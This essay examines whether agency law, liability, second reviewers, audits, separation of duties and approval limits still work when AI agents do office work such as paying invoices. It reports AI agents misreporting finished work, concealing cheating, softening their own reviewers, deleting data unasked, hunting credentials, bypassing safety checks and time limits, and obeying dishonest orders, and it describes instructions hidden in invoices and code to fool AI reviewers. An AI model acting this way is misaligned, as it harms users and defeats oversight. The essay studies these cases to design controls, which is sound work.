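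Lawyers have a similar dispute about agency law, which requires people who act for others to be loyal, disclose important facts, take care and obey lawful instructions. Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents can't fulfil these duties as the law understands them. Their developers, hosts and users all influence them, so it isn't clear whom they serve. They also have no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. An earlier version of the paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, gives the example of a seller who tells an estate agent to hide a crack in a house. A human estate agent may refuse because she could lose her licence, but an AI agent has no licence, so its refusal would have to come from its training or instructions.

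Desai and Riedl agree that penalties don't discipline software, but still find agency law useful as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. They propose using an agent's software interfaces to limit what it can do, and training it to be loyal to the user. They also think software can be required to inform its principal, with little room to disobey. A program can send the manager a copy of every payment, but the false reports of finished work show that the agent's own account needs checking, so it is safer to have the surrounding program do the reporting than the model.

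### Who bears the loss?

When an agent misleads a customer, the business that uses it may have to pay. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. The airline refused to honour it and argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives. A Canadian civil tribunal rejected this defence in 2024. Desai and Riedl explain that without such liability, businesses could keep the good deals their delegates made and disown the bad ones, so nobody could safely deal with a delegate. They also mention a company whose software quoted wrong prices. The company's owner honoured them and kept testing the software to prevent further errors.

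If the invoice agent sends $40,000 to the wrong account and the company can't recover it from the recipient, the company bears the loss unless someone else has to compensate it. A clerk who breached her duties might owe the money, though few clerks could repay that much. Her liability is useful largely because it gives her a reason to be careful, but the AI agent can't repay the money or fear having to.

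The supplier could pay, but *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that suppliers can use their terms of service to cap their liability and make claims harder to bring. Even without a cap, the company may struggle to prove whether the fault lay with the model's developer, the firm that built the agent, or its own instructions. Some legal scholars would hold the supplier responsible for the agent as an employer is for its staff, under a rule known as *respondeat superior*. But that rule covers only what an employee does within the scope of the job, which courts judge partly by whether the employee acted for personal reasons. Cheong and colleagues think such tests fit AI agents badly.

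One proposal is strict liability for certain kinds of harm, so that the injured party doesn't have to prove fault. Courts could also presume that the provider was responsible if it controls the evidence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive combines both ideas for defective products. Such rules would give providers a financial reason to prevent errors, but *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that liability may also tempt them to discard records that could be used against them.

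A company should therefore compare the supplier's liability cap with the largest loss its agent could cause. If the contract limits compensation to a year's fees of $6,000, the company still loses at least $34,000 of the misdirected payment, even if the supplier accepts full blame.

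## Do second reviewers, audits and separation of duties still catch errors?

If an invoice agent sends $40,000 to the wrong account, the company will probably bear the loss. Most offices rely on a second person, such as a colleague or an auditor, to catch such errors before the money goes out. This works only if the second person notices something the first one missed.

### How much does a second reviewer add?

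Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *p* of the wrong invoices they see. How often both miss the same one depends on the error correlation, ρ:

1. For each wrong invoice, give a reviewer 1 if she misses it and 0 if she catches it. Her average score is *p*, and the variance of her score is *p*(1 − *p*).
2. Multiply the two reviewers' scores. The product is 1 only when both miss the invoice, so its average is the chance that both miss.
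3. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. Here the averages multiply to *p*², and the covariance is ρ times the variance.

chance that both miss = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors independently, 1% of errors get past both. If the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.68, the share that gets past both is 0.01 + 0.68 × 0.09, or about 7%. The 0.68 comes from copies of small models answering short questions, so it is only an illustrative value for copies that review invoices.

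If the first reviewer misses an error, the chance that the second also misses it is *p* + ρ(1 − *p*), which is the formula divided by *p*. Safety engineers have long used the same expression for people. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), written for nuclear power plants, defines five levels of dependence between successive human failures. At "high dependence", the chance of a second failure is (1 + *p*)/2, the same expression with ρ = 0.5. The levels are based largely on expert judgement.

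| Second reviewer (each misses 10%) | ρ | Both miss | Caught, out of 1,000 errors the first reviewer missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ("zero dependence") | 0 | 1.0% | 900 |
| "Low dependence" | 0.05 | 1.5% | 855 |
| "Moderate dependence" | 0.14 | 2.3% | 771 |
| A different model (illustrative) | 0.40 | 4.6% | 540 |
| "High dependence" | 0.50 | 5.5% | 450 |
| A copy of the same model (illustrative) | 0.68 | 7.1% | 288 |
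| "Complete dependence" | 1 | 10.0% | 0 |

A second copy may still be worth paying for, since it would catch more than a quarter of the remaining errors for a few cents each. But a manager who expects it to catch 90% will let far too many errors through.

### Do people's double checks work?

Many hospitals require two nurses to verify a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, notes that these checks range from independent to "primed", where the second nurse mainly confirms what the first has found. Both kinds may leave the same record in the patient's file. Nurses also skip checks when they are busy, no colleague is free or the risk seems low.

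Evidence that double checks reduce errors is mixed. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether two checks prevent more errors than one. Most of the studies in that review hadn't defined or measured how independent the second check was. But *Incidence and root causes of medication errors by anesthetists*, a survey in Ethiopia, found that the risk of an error was about 3.5 times higher among anaesthetists who didn't always double-check their drugs. It also cites a US trial with a similar finding. However, careful anaesthetists may make fewer errors for other reasons too.

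*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units for newborns, shows how hard such data are to interpret. Units where a second nurse checked the preparation of every drug were not significantly more or less likely to report frequent errors than units with no second check. Units that double-checked only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors compared with units that checked every drug. Checking some drugs can hardly be worse than checking none, so differences in how units recorded errors, or in why they introduced checks, may explain part of this result.

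*Tool and Trainer* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, measures dependence more directly. People working without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Three independent people of that accuracy would be right 75.6% of the time by majority vote, but actual majority votes were right only 70.5% of the time. Voting therefore improved accuracy by about a third as much as it would have if the people were independent.

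### How well do AI reviewers do?

Companies already use AI to review AI's work, mostly in programming. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found 248,641 code changes on GitHub written by an AI product and reviewed by at least one AI product. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, with some changes counted in both groups. The same product doesn't always mean the same model, but many of these reviewers probably used the same model as the AI that wrote the code.

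A model that grades another model's answers will accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges on multiple-choice tests, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it would have got wrong. A company that upgrades its invoice agent but keeps the old reviewer could therefore see more false alarms.

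A second review may catch more errors if a different model does it. In *When Does a Second Model Help*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also could not verify many of the same-model records.

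If the same model has to both produce and review the work, the review should at least take place in a new session. In Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a review in a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6% (higher is better), compared with 21.7% for a second review in the session that had produced the work. The fresh review wasn't significantly better than a single review in the original session, which scored 27.1%.

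These experiments used planted errors, but Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, used errors that coding agents had made. They collected 90 agent-written repairs to Django, a large web program. All had passed the usual tests, but stricter tests and a further check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each repair at three effort settings and could run the code.

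Opus accepted 45% of the wrong repairs at high effort and 67% at low effort. The smaller models Sonnet and Haiku accepted 49% and 51% at high effort. Across all models and settings, the reviewers accepted 290 of 495 wrong repairs but rejected only 27 of 315 correct ones. Their approval was therefore weak evidence that a repair was right, though their objections were usually worth reading.

Such a reviewer can still help. The researchers found that about one in six Django repairs that pass the usual tests fails the stricter ones. If a reviewer caught 55% of those and rejected no correct ones, the share of wrong repairs among accepted repairs would fall from 16.7% to about 8%. The Opus reviews cost less than 9 cents each on average.

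The 45% figure may overstate how often the reviewers failed. For 32 of the 55 wrong repairs, the original request may not have required what the strict test checked. Without those 32, the researchers could no longer show that more effort led to fewer wrong approvals. Shen and Zhang work for a company whose software puts an AI review before every code change, though their findings do little to promote that software.

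Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, tested AI reviewers on 174 code changes that had each introduced a known defect into a real project. The best reviewers found about a third of the defects, though the strongest models tested, from the GPT-5 family, are no longer the newest. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%, but 78% of its comments were useful, so a manager who read a few of them could easily think it was thorough.

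All these defects had already got past whatever review the projects gave them, so finding a third is better than it sounds. The benchmark includes no defects that the projects caught in time, so the result doesn't show how many defects people catch in general. Pereira and colleagues advise using AI reviewers to help people rather than to decide alone whether to accept a change.

### Persuading the reviewer

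An AI reviewer may also fail because it believes the explanation that comes with the work. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, reports that some write-ups convinced reviewers that an agent had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Attempts that cheated and exaggerated could look better than honest ones, so a reviewer's score was sometimes a poor guide to real progress.

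In one case, several agents separately tried to improve the same score, and Greenblatt asked a model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. The model didn't mention that one approach had done well by blatantly cheating, and he wasted time having it tune the combination. When he asked about cheating, it told him immediately.

Greenblatt also found that when agents launched their own reviewers, they sometimes gave them instructions that led to softer reviews. The program around the agent should therefore start the reviewer, with instructions the agent can't change. At the invoice desk, the program could send the reviewer the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery note, but leave out the first agent's reasons for paying. Greenblatt's reviewers did better when he named the type of cheating to look for, so "check whether the goods arrived" is probably a better instruction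 than "review this payment".

Outsiders can deliberately mislead an AI reviewer. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection of code, but concedes that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewer in the code, a risk it says human reviewers don't face. A supplier could do the same by writing in an invoice that any AI reading it should approve the payment. The paper also accepts that a model may miss the kind of security flaw it tends to write, and recommends using several reviewers based on different models.

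### Can people keep up?

A company whose AI reviewers miss many errors can have its staff check the agent's work instead, but an agent can produce work faster than people can check it. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers showing that review time per code change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. If an invoice agent clears 1,000 invoices a day and a clerk needs two minutes to check each one, a day's invoices take more than 33 hours to check, or about a full day's work for four people.

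A better agent doesn't make it easier for the clerk to stay attentive. If one invoice in 200 is wrong, she will approve 199 for each one she should stop, much as observers in Mackworth's clock test watched a pointer for an occasional double step. Polished work may also make her less suspicious. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, 2026) found that reviewers expressed more neutral or positive emotions about AI-written code changes than about human ones, although the AI's code contained more redundancy. This is only weak evidence of over-reliance, because a careful reviewer can also write a friendly comment.

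Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on its own research tasks. *The Oversight Fallacy*, their report for the research institute Data & Society, divides oversight into auditing finished work, monitoring work in progress, and steering the agent beforehand through instructions and limits.

Even a small task can take a lot of work to audit. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and retracing their work would have meant reading 7,230 words.

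Checking only the answer can miss a serious error. In the laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those results, but it used one fly to stand for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the scientists at first thought the agent had succeeded. At the invoice desk, an agent that checked one delivery note and applied the result to the whole batch would also look right whenever all the goods had arrived.

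Monitoring leaves less time to think, because the agent keeps working while the person reads. Passi and Singh recommend showing people a few signs of trouble instead of everything the agent does. The laboratory's lead researcher used a graph of a walking fly's left and right legs, which should move alternately. If the graph showed otherwise, something had already gone wrong. But the graph could look normal when every label was off by one video frame, for instance because one programming language counts from zero and another from one. A daily comparison of payments with the bank balance would have similar limits. It could reveal a missing payment but not a correct amount sent to the wrong supplier.

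People who steer an agent do some of their work before the job starts. The laboratory's scientists disagreed about how much of the method to specify. Short instructions let the agent choose a bad method, while detailed ones required the scientists to do much of the thinking themselves. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with short instructions but used more tokens with detailed ones.

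Passi and Singh conclude that it is unfair to make a person responsible for an agent without giving them the time, information and authority to stop it. Their report draws on close observation of one laboratory and doesn't measure how often reviewers miss errors. But it shows that a manager who assigns a clerk to "check the agent" also has to decide what she should look at and how many invoices she can realistically check.

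### Do people and AI make different errors?

A person and a model might complement each other even if both make many errors. *Human-AI Complementarity* tested this by asking people and an AI rater whether statements were factually correct. A majority vote of people was right 80.6% of the time, and the AI was right 87.7% of the time. Using the AI's rating where its confidence was above 62% and people's ratings for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. This helped because people were right on 71.3% of the remaining statements and the AI on only 60.5%.

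*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found larger gains from combining people and AI on 122 items where the AI was unsure. People and AI were about equally accurate on their own, but three ways of combining them raised the odds of a right answer to 2.7–2.8 times those of people alone. In one of the three, people worked without AI help, so its gain suggests that people and the AI tended to be wrong on different items.

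Both methods depend on the AI having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, which many agents don't reliably have. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing decisions instead of confidence:

1. A person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

If a second person decides only the cases where the first person and an AI disagree, the result is the same as a majority vote of all three. This method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of people alone and needed 28–44% fewer human decisions. It can't catch an error that the first person and the AI share, so the correlation between their errors still matters.

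Using AI may even make people's errors less alike. In the cancer experiment, people who had AI help during diagnosis were more accurate than those without it, and a measure of how many errors they had in common was lower (25.7, compared with 47.1), even though they all had help from the same system.

These studies used separate questions with clear answers, not long jobs such as reconciling a month of accounts. They still give good reason to prefer a mixed pair to two copies of one model, provided the clerk works independently. If she sees "approved" on the screen before she opens the invoice, she may simply agree, like the second nurse who only confirms what the first one found.

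### Why sampling may work better on agents than on people

An auditor can find a common defect without checking every file. If 2% of files contain the defect, a random sample of 150 has about a 5% chance (0.98¹⁵⁰) of including none of them, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. In a large collection, the total number of files barely affects these probabilities.

An audit of one AI agent's work may reveal much more than an audit of one person's, because copies of an agent share the same weights, which is also why a copy is a poor second reviewer. If an auditor finds that one of ten clerks has misread an American date, the other nine may read such dates correctly, but if a copy of an agent has misread it, the other copies probably make the same mistake. The company can then search all its American invoices for the mistake and correct the instructions for every copy.

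The auditor should first check whether the error recurs, because agents can also fail at random. She can run the same invoice through five fresh sessions. If all five misread the date, the error probably has a shared cause. If only one does, searching similar invoices may find few other errors, and she will learn more by measuring how often such errors happen.

Expecting an audit gives a clerk a reason to be careful but may not affect an agent, so an audit of an agent's work is useful mostly for what it finds. The company should wait until the work is finished to choose which invoices to audit, so that the agent can't treat them differently.

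Sampling works much less well for rare defects:

| Share of files with the defect | Chance that 150 files include one | Files needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 150 |
| 0.5% | 53% | 600 |
| 0.1% | 14% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 30,000 |

An agent might handle ordinary invoices correctly but make errors whenever a supplier changes its bank account. If this affects ten of 20,000 invoices, a random sample of 150 has only about a 7% chance of including one, although each could involve a large loss. The auditor should also pick invoices from unusual groups, such as those with new bank details, very large amounts or several credit notes. Errors with a trigger that nobody has thought of will still be hard to find.

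The auditor also has to recognise the defect. If she notices it only half the time, a defect in 2% of files is as hard to find as one in 1% that she always notices, and her chance of finding it in 150 files falls from 95% to 78%. If she notices it one time in ten, the chance is 26%. If she can't recognise it at all, a larger sample won't help. This could easily happen if the auditor is another copy of the same model, or if the agent used one fly to represent all of them and a human auditor sees only the final figures.

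### Separation of duties when both roles run on one model

Separation of duties mainly protects a company against fraud by one person. If the same clerk can add a supplier, approve its invoice and release the payment, she can invent a supplier and pay herself. If three people do these jobs, she needs accomplices. Suppose one employee in 100 would join such a fraud, independently of the others. Then both employees would be willing in only one pair in 10,000, and those two would still have to find each other without approaching someone who would report them.

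Having one copy of a model approve invoices and another pay them adds much less protection than giving those jobs to two people. A copy wouldn't steal for personal gain, but an outsider could trick it with text hidden in a supplier's PDF. If both copies read that PDF, text that works on one will probably work on the other. An agent may also find accomplices more easily than a person would. In the ExploitGym incident, hundreds of agents joined an attack within hours.

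Separating duties between copies can still help if the copies have different information and tools. For example, the approving copy might read the supplier's PDF but be unable to release money. The paying copy might receive only a supplier number and an amount, while an ordinary program takes the account number from a file that neither copy can change. An instruction hidden in the PDF then couldn't reach the paying copy directly or change the account number, but it could still lead the approving copy to accept a false amount.

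Separate roles offer even less protection against honest errors that both copies share. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes an investment system with 44 specialised agents. Twenty-one of them propose ways to divide the money, and each reviews two of the others' proposals before they all vote. A risk agent assesses every proposal, and a chief investment agent makes the final choice. This appears to be more scrutiny than most investment committees could provide.

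Ang and colleagues, who run companies that develop AI for investing, acknowledge that if all these agents use the same model, their errors may be correlated in ways the reviews don't detect. What looks like 21 different methods could then be "a single hidden bet". One agent's job is to propose something as different as possible from the rest. In a test run, 18 of the other agents ranked its proposal last, and the chief investment agent gave it a weight of only 2.7%. A dissenting agent can propose an alternative, but it can't ensure that agents with a shared bias will take the alternative seriously.

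People have the final say in this system, but Ang and colleagues warn that an investment committee may rubber-stamp the report. They suggest that the committee record its response to every departure from the investment rules flagged in the report. This gives members a reason to read those items, but it doesn't help catch problems that no agent has flagged.

They recommend using models from several developers, combined with programs that follow fixed rules, to make the agents' errors less alike. Their system already uses such programs for its calculations, so they think shared errors are mainly a risk where a model interprets evidence or judges the options. An invoice desk could use a simple program to compare every account number with the supplier file. The program would miss a suspicious freight charge, but it would flag a wrong account number even if the invoice came with a persuasive explanation.

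## Do approval limits and the duty to stop and ask still contain the damage?

Reviews and audits catch some errors before they cost anything. Approval limits cap what one delegate can lose through the errors that get past them. A company might let a clerk pay invoices of up to $500 alone, require the manager's signature up to $5,000, and send anything larger to the finance director. It might also give the clerk access to the supplier ledger but not the payroll, and require a sign-off for steps that are hard to undo, such as deleting a supplier's records.

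### What the written limits leave out

These rules can be short because the clerk fills in what they leave out. If the manager asks her to clear out the old supplier files, she will keep any contract that is still in force without being told. She knows she could lose her job for shredding the wrong box. Shredding forty boxes also takes an afternoon, so a colleague may well come past and ask what she is doing.

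An AI agent may get the same short instruction without these protections. Passi and Singh point out that the user also delegates discretion, because the agent decides how to do the job. In its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI warned that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can mask commands that destroy data. The agent has no job to lose, and it can delete many folders before anyone notices.

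Spending limits depend on slowness too. The most a company can lose before someone steps in is

limit per payment × payments per hour × hours until someone steps in

Suppose a clerk with a limit of $500 per payment makes 20 payments an hour, and the manager notices a problem after three hours. The company can lose at most $30,000. An agent making 600 payments an hour under the same limit could lose $900,000 in that time. A daily cap of $30,000 would restore the original maximum loss however fast the agent works, but the payment system has to apply the cap to all copies of the agent combined. If each copy had its own cap, ten copies could spend $300,000.

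### Agents that went too far

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, several developers reported that it had deleted data without being told to. Matt Shumer, an investor, said an agent running the Sol version of the model deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Nolan reports that Shumer had given the agent fewer safety restrictions than normal and that it worked alone for more than an hour before he stopped it. Bruno Lemos, a developer, lost a production database, which holds a live product's data. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), nobody had asked the model to run the "destructive integration tests" that wiped it.

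OpenAI investigated a handful of these reports, and Willison (2026) quotes the findings of Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex. The deletions were most common when users gave Codex full access and ran it without automatic review or a sandbox, which is meant to keep an agent's commands from affecting anything outside a restricted area. On many computers, a setting called $HOME holds the location of the user's personal folder. The model tried to change this setting to create a temporary folder, then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

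Vaughan claims that none of the reported deletions happened behind a sandbox or an approval step. OpenAI says only that this was "most commonly" the case, and a user whose sandbox blocked a deletion would have had nothing to report. The $HOME error also doesn't explain the lost database. The more obvious gap in that case was that the agent's tests could reach live data.

In an earlier case, GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a script to remove temporary folders. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* reports that a misplaced backslash made the script erase a Reddit user's whole drive.

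Developers have had similar trouble with their own agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from an internal log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are versions of a program stored on a server. In another, an agent tried to restructure a production database. Anthropic calls such agents "overeager", meaning they try to help but take initiative the user didn't intend. It distinguishes overeagerness from honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges what its action will affect.

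| Case | What the agent did | Safeguard that was missing or failed |
|---|---|---|
| Shumer's Mac | Deleted almost all his files | He had loosened the restrictions, and nobody stepped in for over an hour |
| Lemos's database | Ran tests that wiped live data | Nothing kept the tests away from the live database |
| The Reddit user's drive | Wrote a cleanup script that erased everything | The script could delete files outside the project, and nobody caught the error before it ran |
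| Anthropic's branches | Deleted remote branches | Nothing made the agent confirm what the user meant |

In one example from Anthropic's log, an agent whose login failed began searching settings files for other credentials it could use. In another, an agent whose command failed a safety check tried again with an option that skips the check. A clerk who can't open the ledger would normally call the IT department rather than search colleagues' desks for a password. A company that leaves passwords where employees can find them therefore relies on their restraint more than it may realise.

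Claude Code used to ask the user by default before it ran a command or modified a file, but Anthropic later changed this rule. In the new "auto mode", an automatic check blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or outside what the user authorised, and allows the rest. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, a person has to decide. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that this would be the standard setting for several subscription plans from 14 August. OpenAI's first response to the July deletions was milder. It updated its documentation, steered users towards safer settings and added safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

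### The same accident with a person at the keyboard

People with full access also delete the wrong things. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, was trying to repair a database copy on a secondary server. He deleted the data on the main server because he thought he was working on the secondary one. According to GitLab's published account, he noticed within a second or two, but about 300 gigabytes had already gone. The regular backups were not working, and GitLab recovered most of its data only because someone had happened to make a copy about six hours earlier.

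This accident closely resembles the $HOME deletions. In both cases, someone with permission to delete anything chose the wrong target, and the computer ran the command too fast for anyone to stop it. A sandbox or a working backup would have helped in either case, so the July losses can't be blamed on AI alone. Many of these agents also had far more access than a new employee would get, because a coding agent often runs under its user's account and can do whatever that user can.

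Access is only part of the explanation. The GitLab engineer was doing the job he had set out to do, but Lemos's agent ran tests that nobody had requested. These cases don't show whether agents or people delete the wrong data more often per hour of work.

### Do agents stop when they should?

A limit that says "ask if you are unsure" works only if the delegate recognises when to ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how often Claude Code stops for its user. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, these were the most common reasons for stopping:

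| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

So agents stop and ask, and they ask more when the work is harder. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Anthropic also used Claude to sort the reasons for stopping, and product features may have caused some of the stops. A count of questions also leaves out those the agent should have asked but didn't. An invoice agent that asks ten times a day about date formats and never about a changed bank account would look cautious in such data.

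Tests with known rules show more clearly when an agent should have asked and didn't. In the simulated patient cases by Vasudevan and colleagues, agents sometimes acted without permission even when they reached every required outcome. Agents also need an accepted way to stop. When Zhong and colleagues let GPT-5 flag impossible tasks to a person, it cheated much less. A manager should therefore give the invoice agent a "hold and ask" option and not count held invoices as failures when she evaluates it.

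### Do people read what they approve?

Asking for permission is useful only if the person asked considers the request. Claude Code users approved 97% of requests for permission but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. The difference suggests that people pay more attention to one decision about the whole job than to a long series of small ones. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, though, because most requests were probably harmless. Users may also have rejected plans simply because they wanted something else.

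Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid testers. The testers worked on coding tasks and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while an automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

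Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic check performed as well late in a session as it did early on. The testers' decline resembles the vigilance decrement in Mackworth's clock test, except that here the work itself produced the monotony. Each extra request for approval may have made testers less likely to give the next one proper attention.

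The testers also added little to the automatic check, catching 6 of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%. If their misses had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16. A manager who reviews what an automatic check lets through may therefore catch even less than her own catch rate suggests.

These figures may understate how well people perform at work, because the testers weren't protecting their own projects. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that fewer interruptions are safe. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Like the agent it was checking, it misjudged how much an instruction allowed. For instance, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change,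 as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Frequent approval requests also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users had used that mode or told the program to stop asking about a general class of commands. In its study of autonomy, new users let Claude Code work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

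Experienced users may still be supervising, since they interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that people move from approving every action to watching and stepping in, and advises regulators not to require approval each time. Watching and stepping in may suit programming, where people can run the result to see whether it works. It is riskier for payments, because a correct and an incorrect transfer look the same until someone compares the account numbers. Passi and Singh add that a pause button doesn't help unless the user can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it.

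### A clerk can refuse

Sometimes the manager is the one who wants something dishonest. A finance manager might ask a clerk to date December's invoices in January, so that the earlier year's costs look lower. The clerk may refuse, or tell an auditor. The clerk's refusal protects the company's owners, its lenders and the tax office.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, measured how often people and models refuse. Their main experiment used a die-roll game, in which a higher reported number earns more money:

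1. 390 people acted as principals. Each wrote instructions for someone else to report ten die rolls, knowing that the principal would earn one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six.
2. Another 975 people received these instructions and reported the rolls. They could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the principal wanted, so refusing to cheat could cost them money.
3. Language models received the same instructions.

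Both people and models overwhelmingly followed honest instructions. They differed when the instructions were to cheat fully by reporting a six for every die roll. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of these instructions and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%, while many of the people reported the true rolls instead.

In a second experiment, participants declared their income from a small task, with a 35% tax going to the Red Cross. All four models usually obeyed when told to declare nothing, though less often than when told to misreport dice rolls. Across both experiments, people carried out about 25–40% of the fully dishonest instructions, and models about 60–95%.

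Warnings helped somewhat, and the most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting, placed after the principal's instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity worked well on GPT-4 but much less well on the three newer models in the die-roll game. A dishonest manager won't add the explicit ban herself, but the company's program could add it to every instruction she sends.

All four models are now old, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to current agents. Later models may refuse more often, but GPT-4o and the other newer models in the study were harder to restrain than GPT-4, so a company can't assume that each version will be better. It can test a current agent by telling it to backdate an invoice in a copy of the ledger. The human figures may also understate how often employees obey, because the participants were strangers working online for small sums, while an employee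 who refuses an order could lose her job.

Managers rarely include refusal in lists of controls, probably because they write them with dishonest or careless subordinates in mind. Yet separation of duties depends on subordinates refusing improper orders. Suppose a finance manager needs three clerks to carry out such an order, and each has a 40% chance of obeying, independently of the others. All three would obey about 6% of the time. If she instead needs three AI agents that each obey 95% of the time, all three would obey at least 85% of the time, and more often if they are copies that tend to respond alike.

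An agent also makes it easier to avoid giving a plainly dishonest order. In other experiments with the die-roll game, Köbis and colleagues had people delegate to a simple program instead of a language model. The share of people who stayed honest depended on how they gave their instructions.

| How the participant reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | about 95% |
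| Told the program exactly what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A vague goal let people profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it. At the invoice desk, the instruction "keep as much cash in the bank as you can this quarter" could have the same effect. A clerk might ask whether the manager wants to pay suppliers late. If an agent holds back payments without asking, the manager can say she never told it to. Instructions that set a goal should therefore include the rules the agent must follow, such as paying every undisputed invoice by its due date. The company should also send a copy of the instructions to someone the manager doesn't control, since the agent may not report her.

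### Limits that don't rely on the agent's judgement

The spending limit carries over best from employees to agents if the bank or the payment program enforces it. The bank can reject any payment above $500 from the agent's account, whatever the agent's reasons. The same limit is much weaker if it is only written in the agent's instructions, since the agent can misread it, lose it when its context is compacted, or find a reason to make an exception.

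The agent also must not be able to change the limit. Passi and Singh describe an early system, Sakana AI's "AI Scientist", whose users could limit how long an experiment ran. When experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Similarly, an invoice agent that can edit supplier records can get around a rule to pay only approved suppliers. Even technical barriers can fail. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, so a company shouldn't rely on a single barrier.

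Making actions reversible helps when an agent, or a person, gets past the other limits. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files within a project without a separate check, because people can review the edits through version control, which keeps the earlier versions. An invoice desk could have the agent prepare payments during the day and release them the next morning, so that anyone can cancel them overnight. Deletions could go to an archive that the agent can't empty. The company should also practise restoring data from its backups, because they may not work, as GitLab discovered.

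Few of an agent's actions are irreversible, but a long job may still include one. Anthropic found that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls appeared irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer). If such actions were spread evenly, a job with 100 tool calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). In practice, some jobs will have many and others none, and most irreversible actions do no harm. The company should identify which of its agent's tools can take irreversible actions and put its strictest limits on those.

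Staged release matters more for agents than for people because every copy can start using a bad rule at once. The company can limit the damage by trying a new rule at one branch for two weeks and then adding the others gradually. Anthropic did something similar with auto mode, which it left optional for business customers at first so that their administrators could review it. A short trial won't reveal every problem, since two weeks in March will show little about how the agent handles the year-end accounts.

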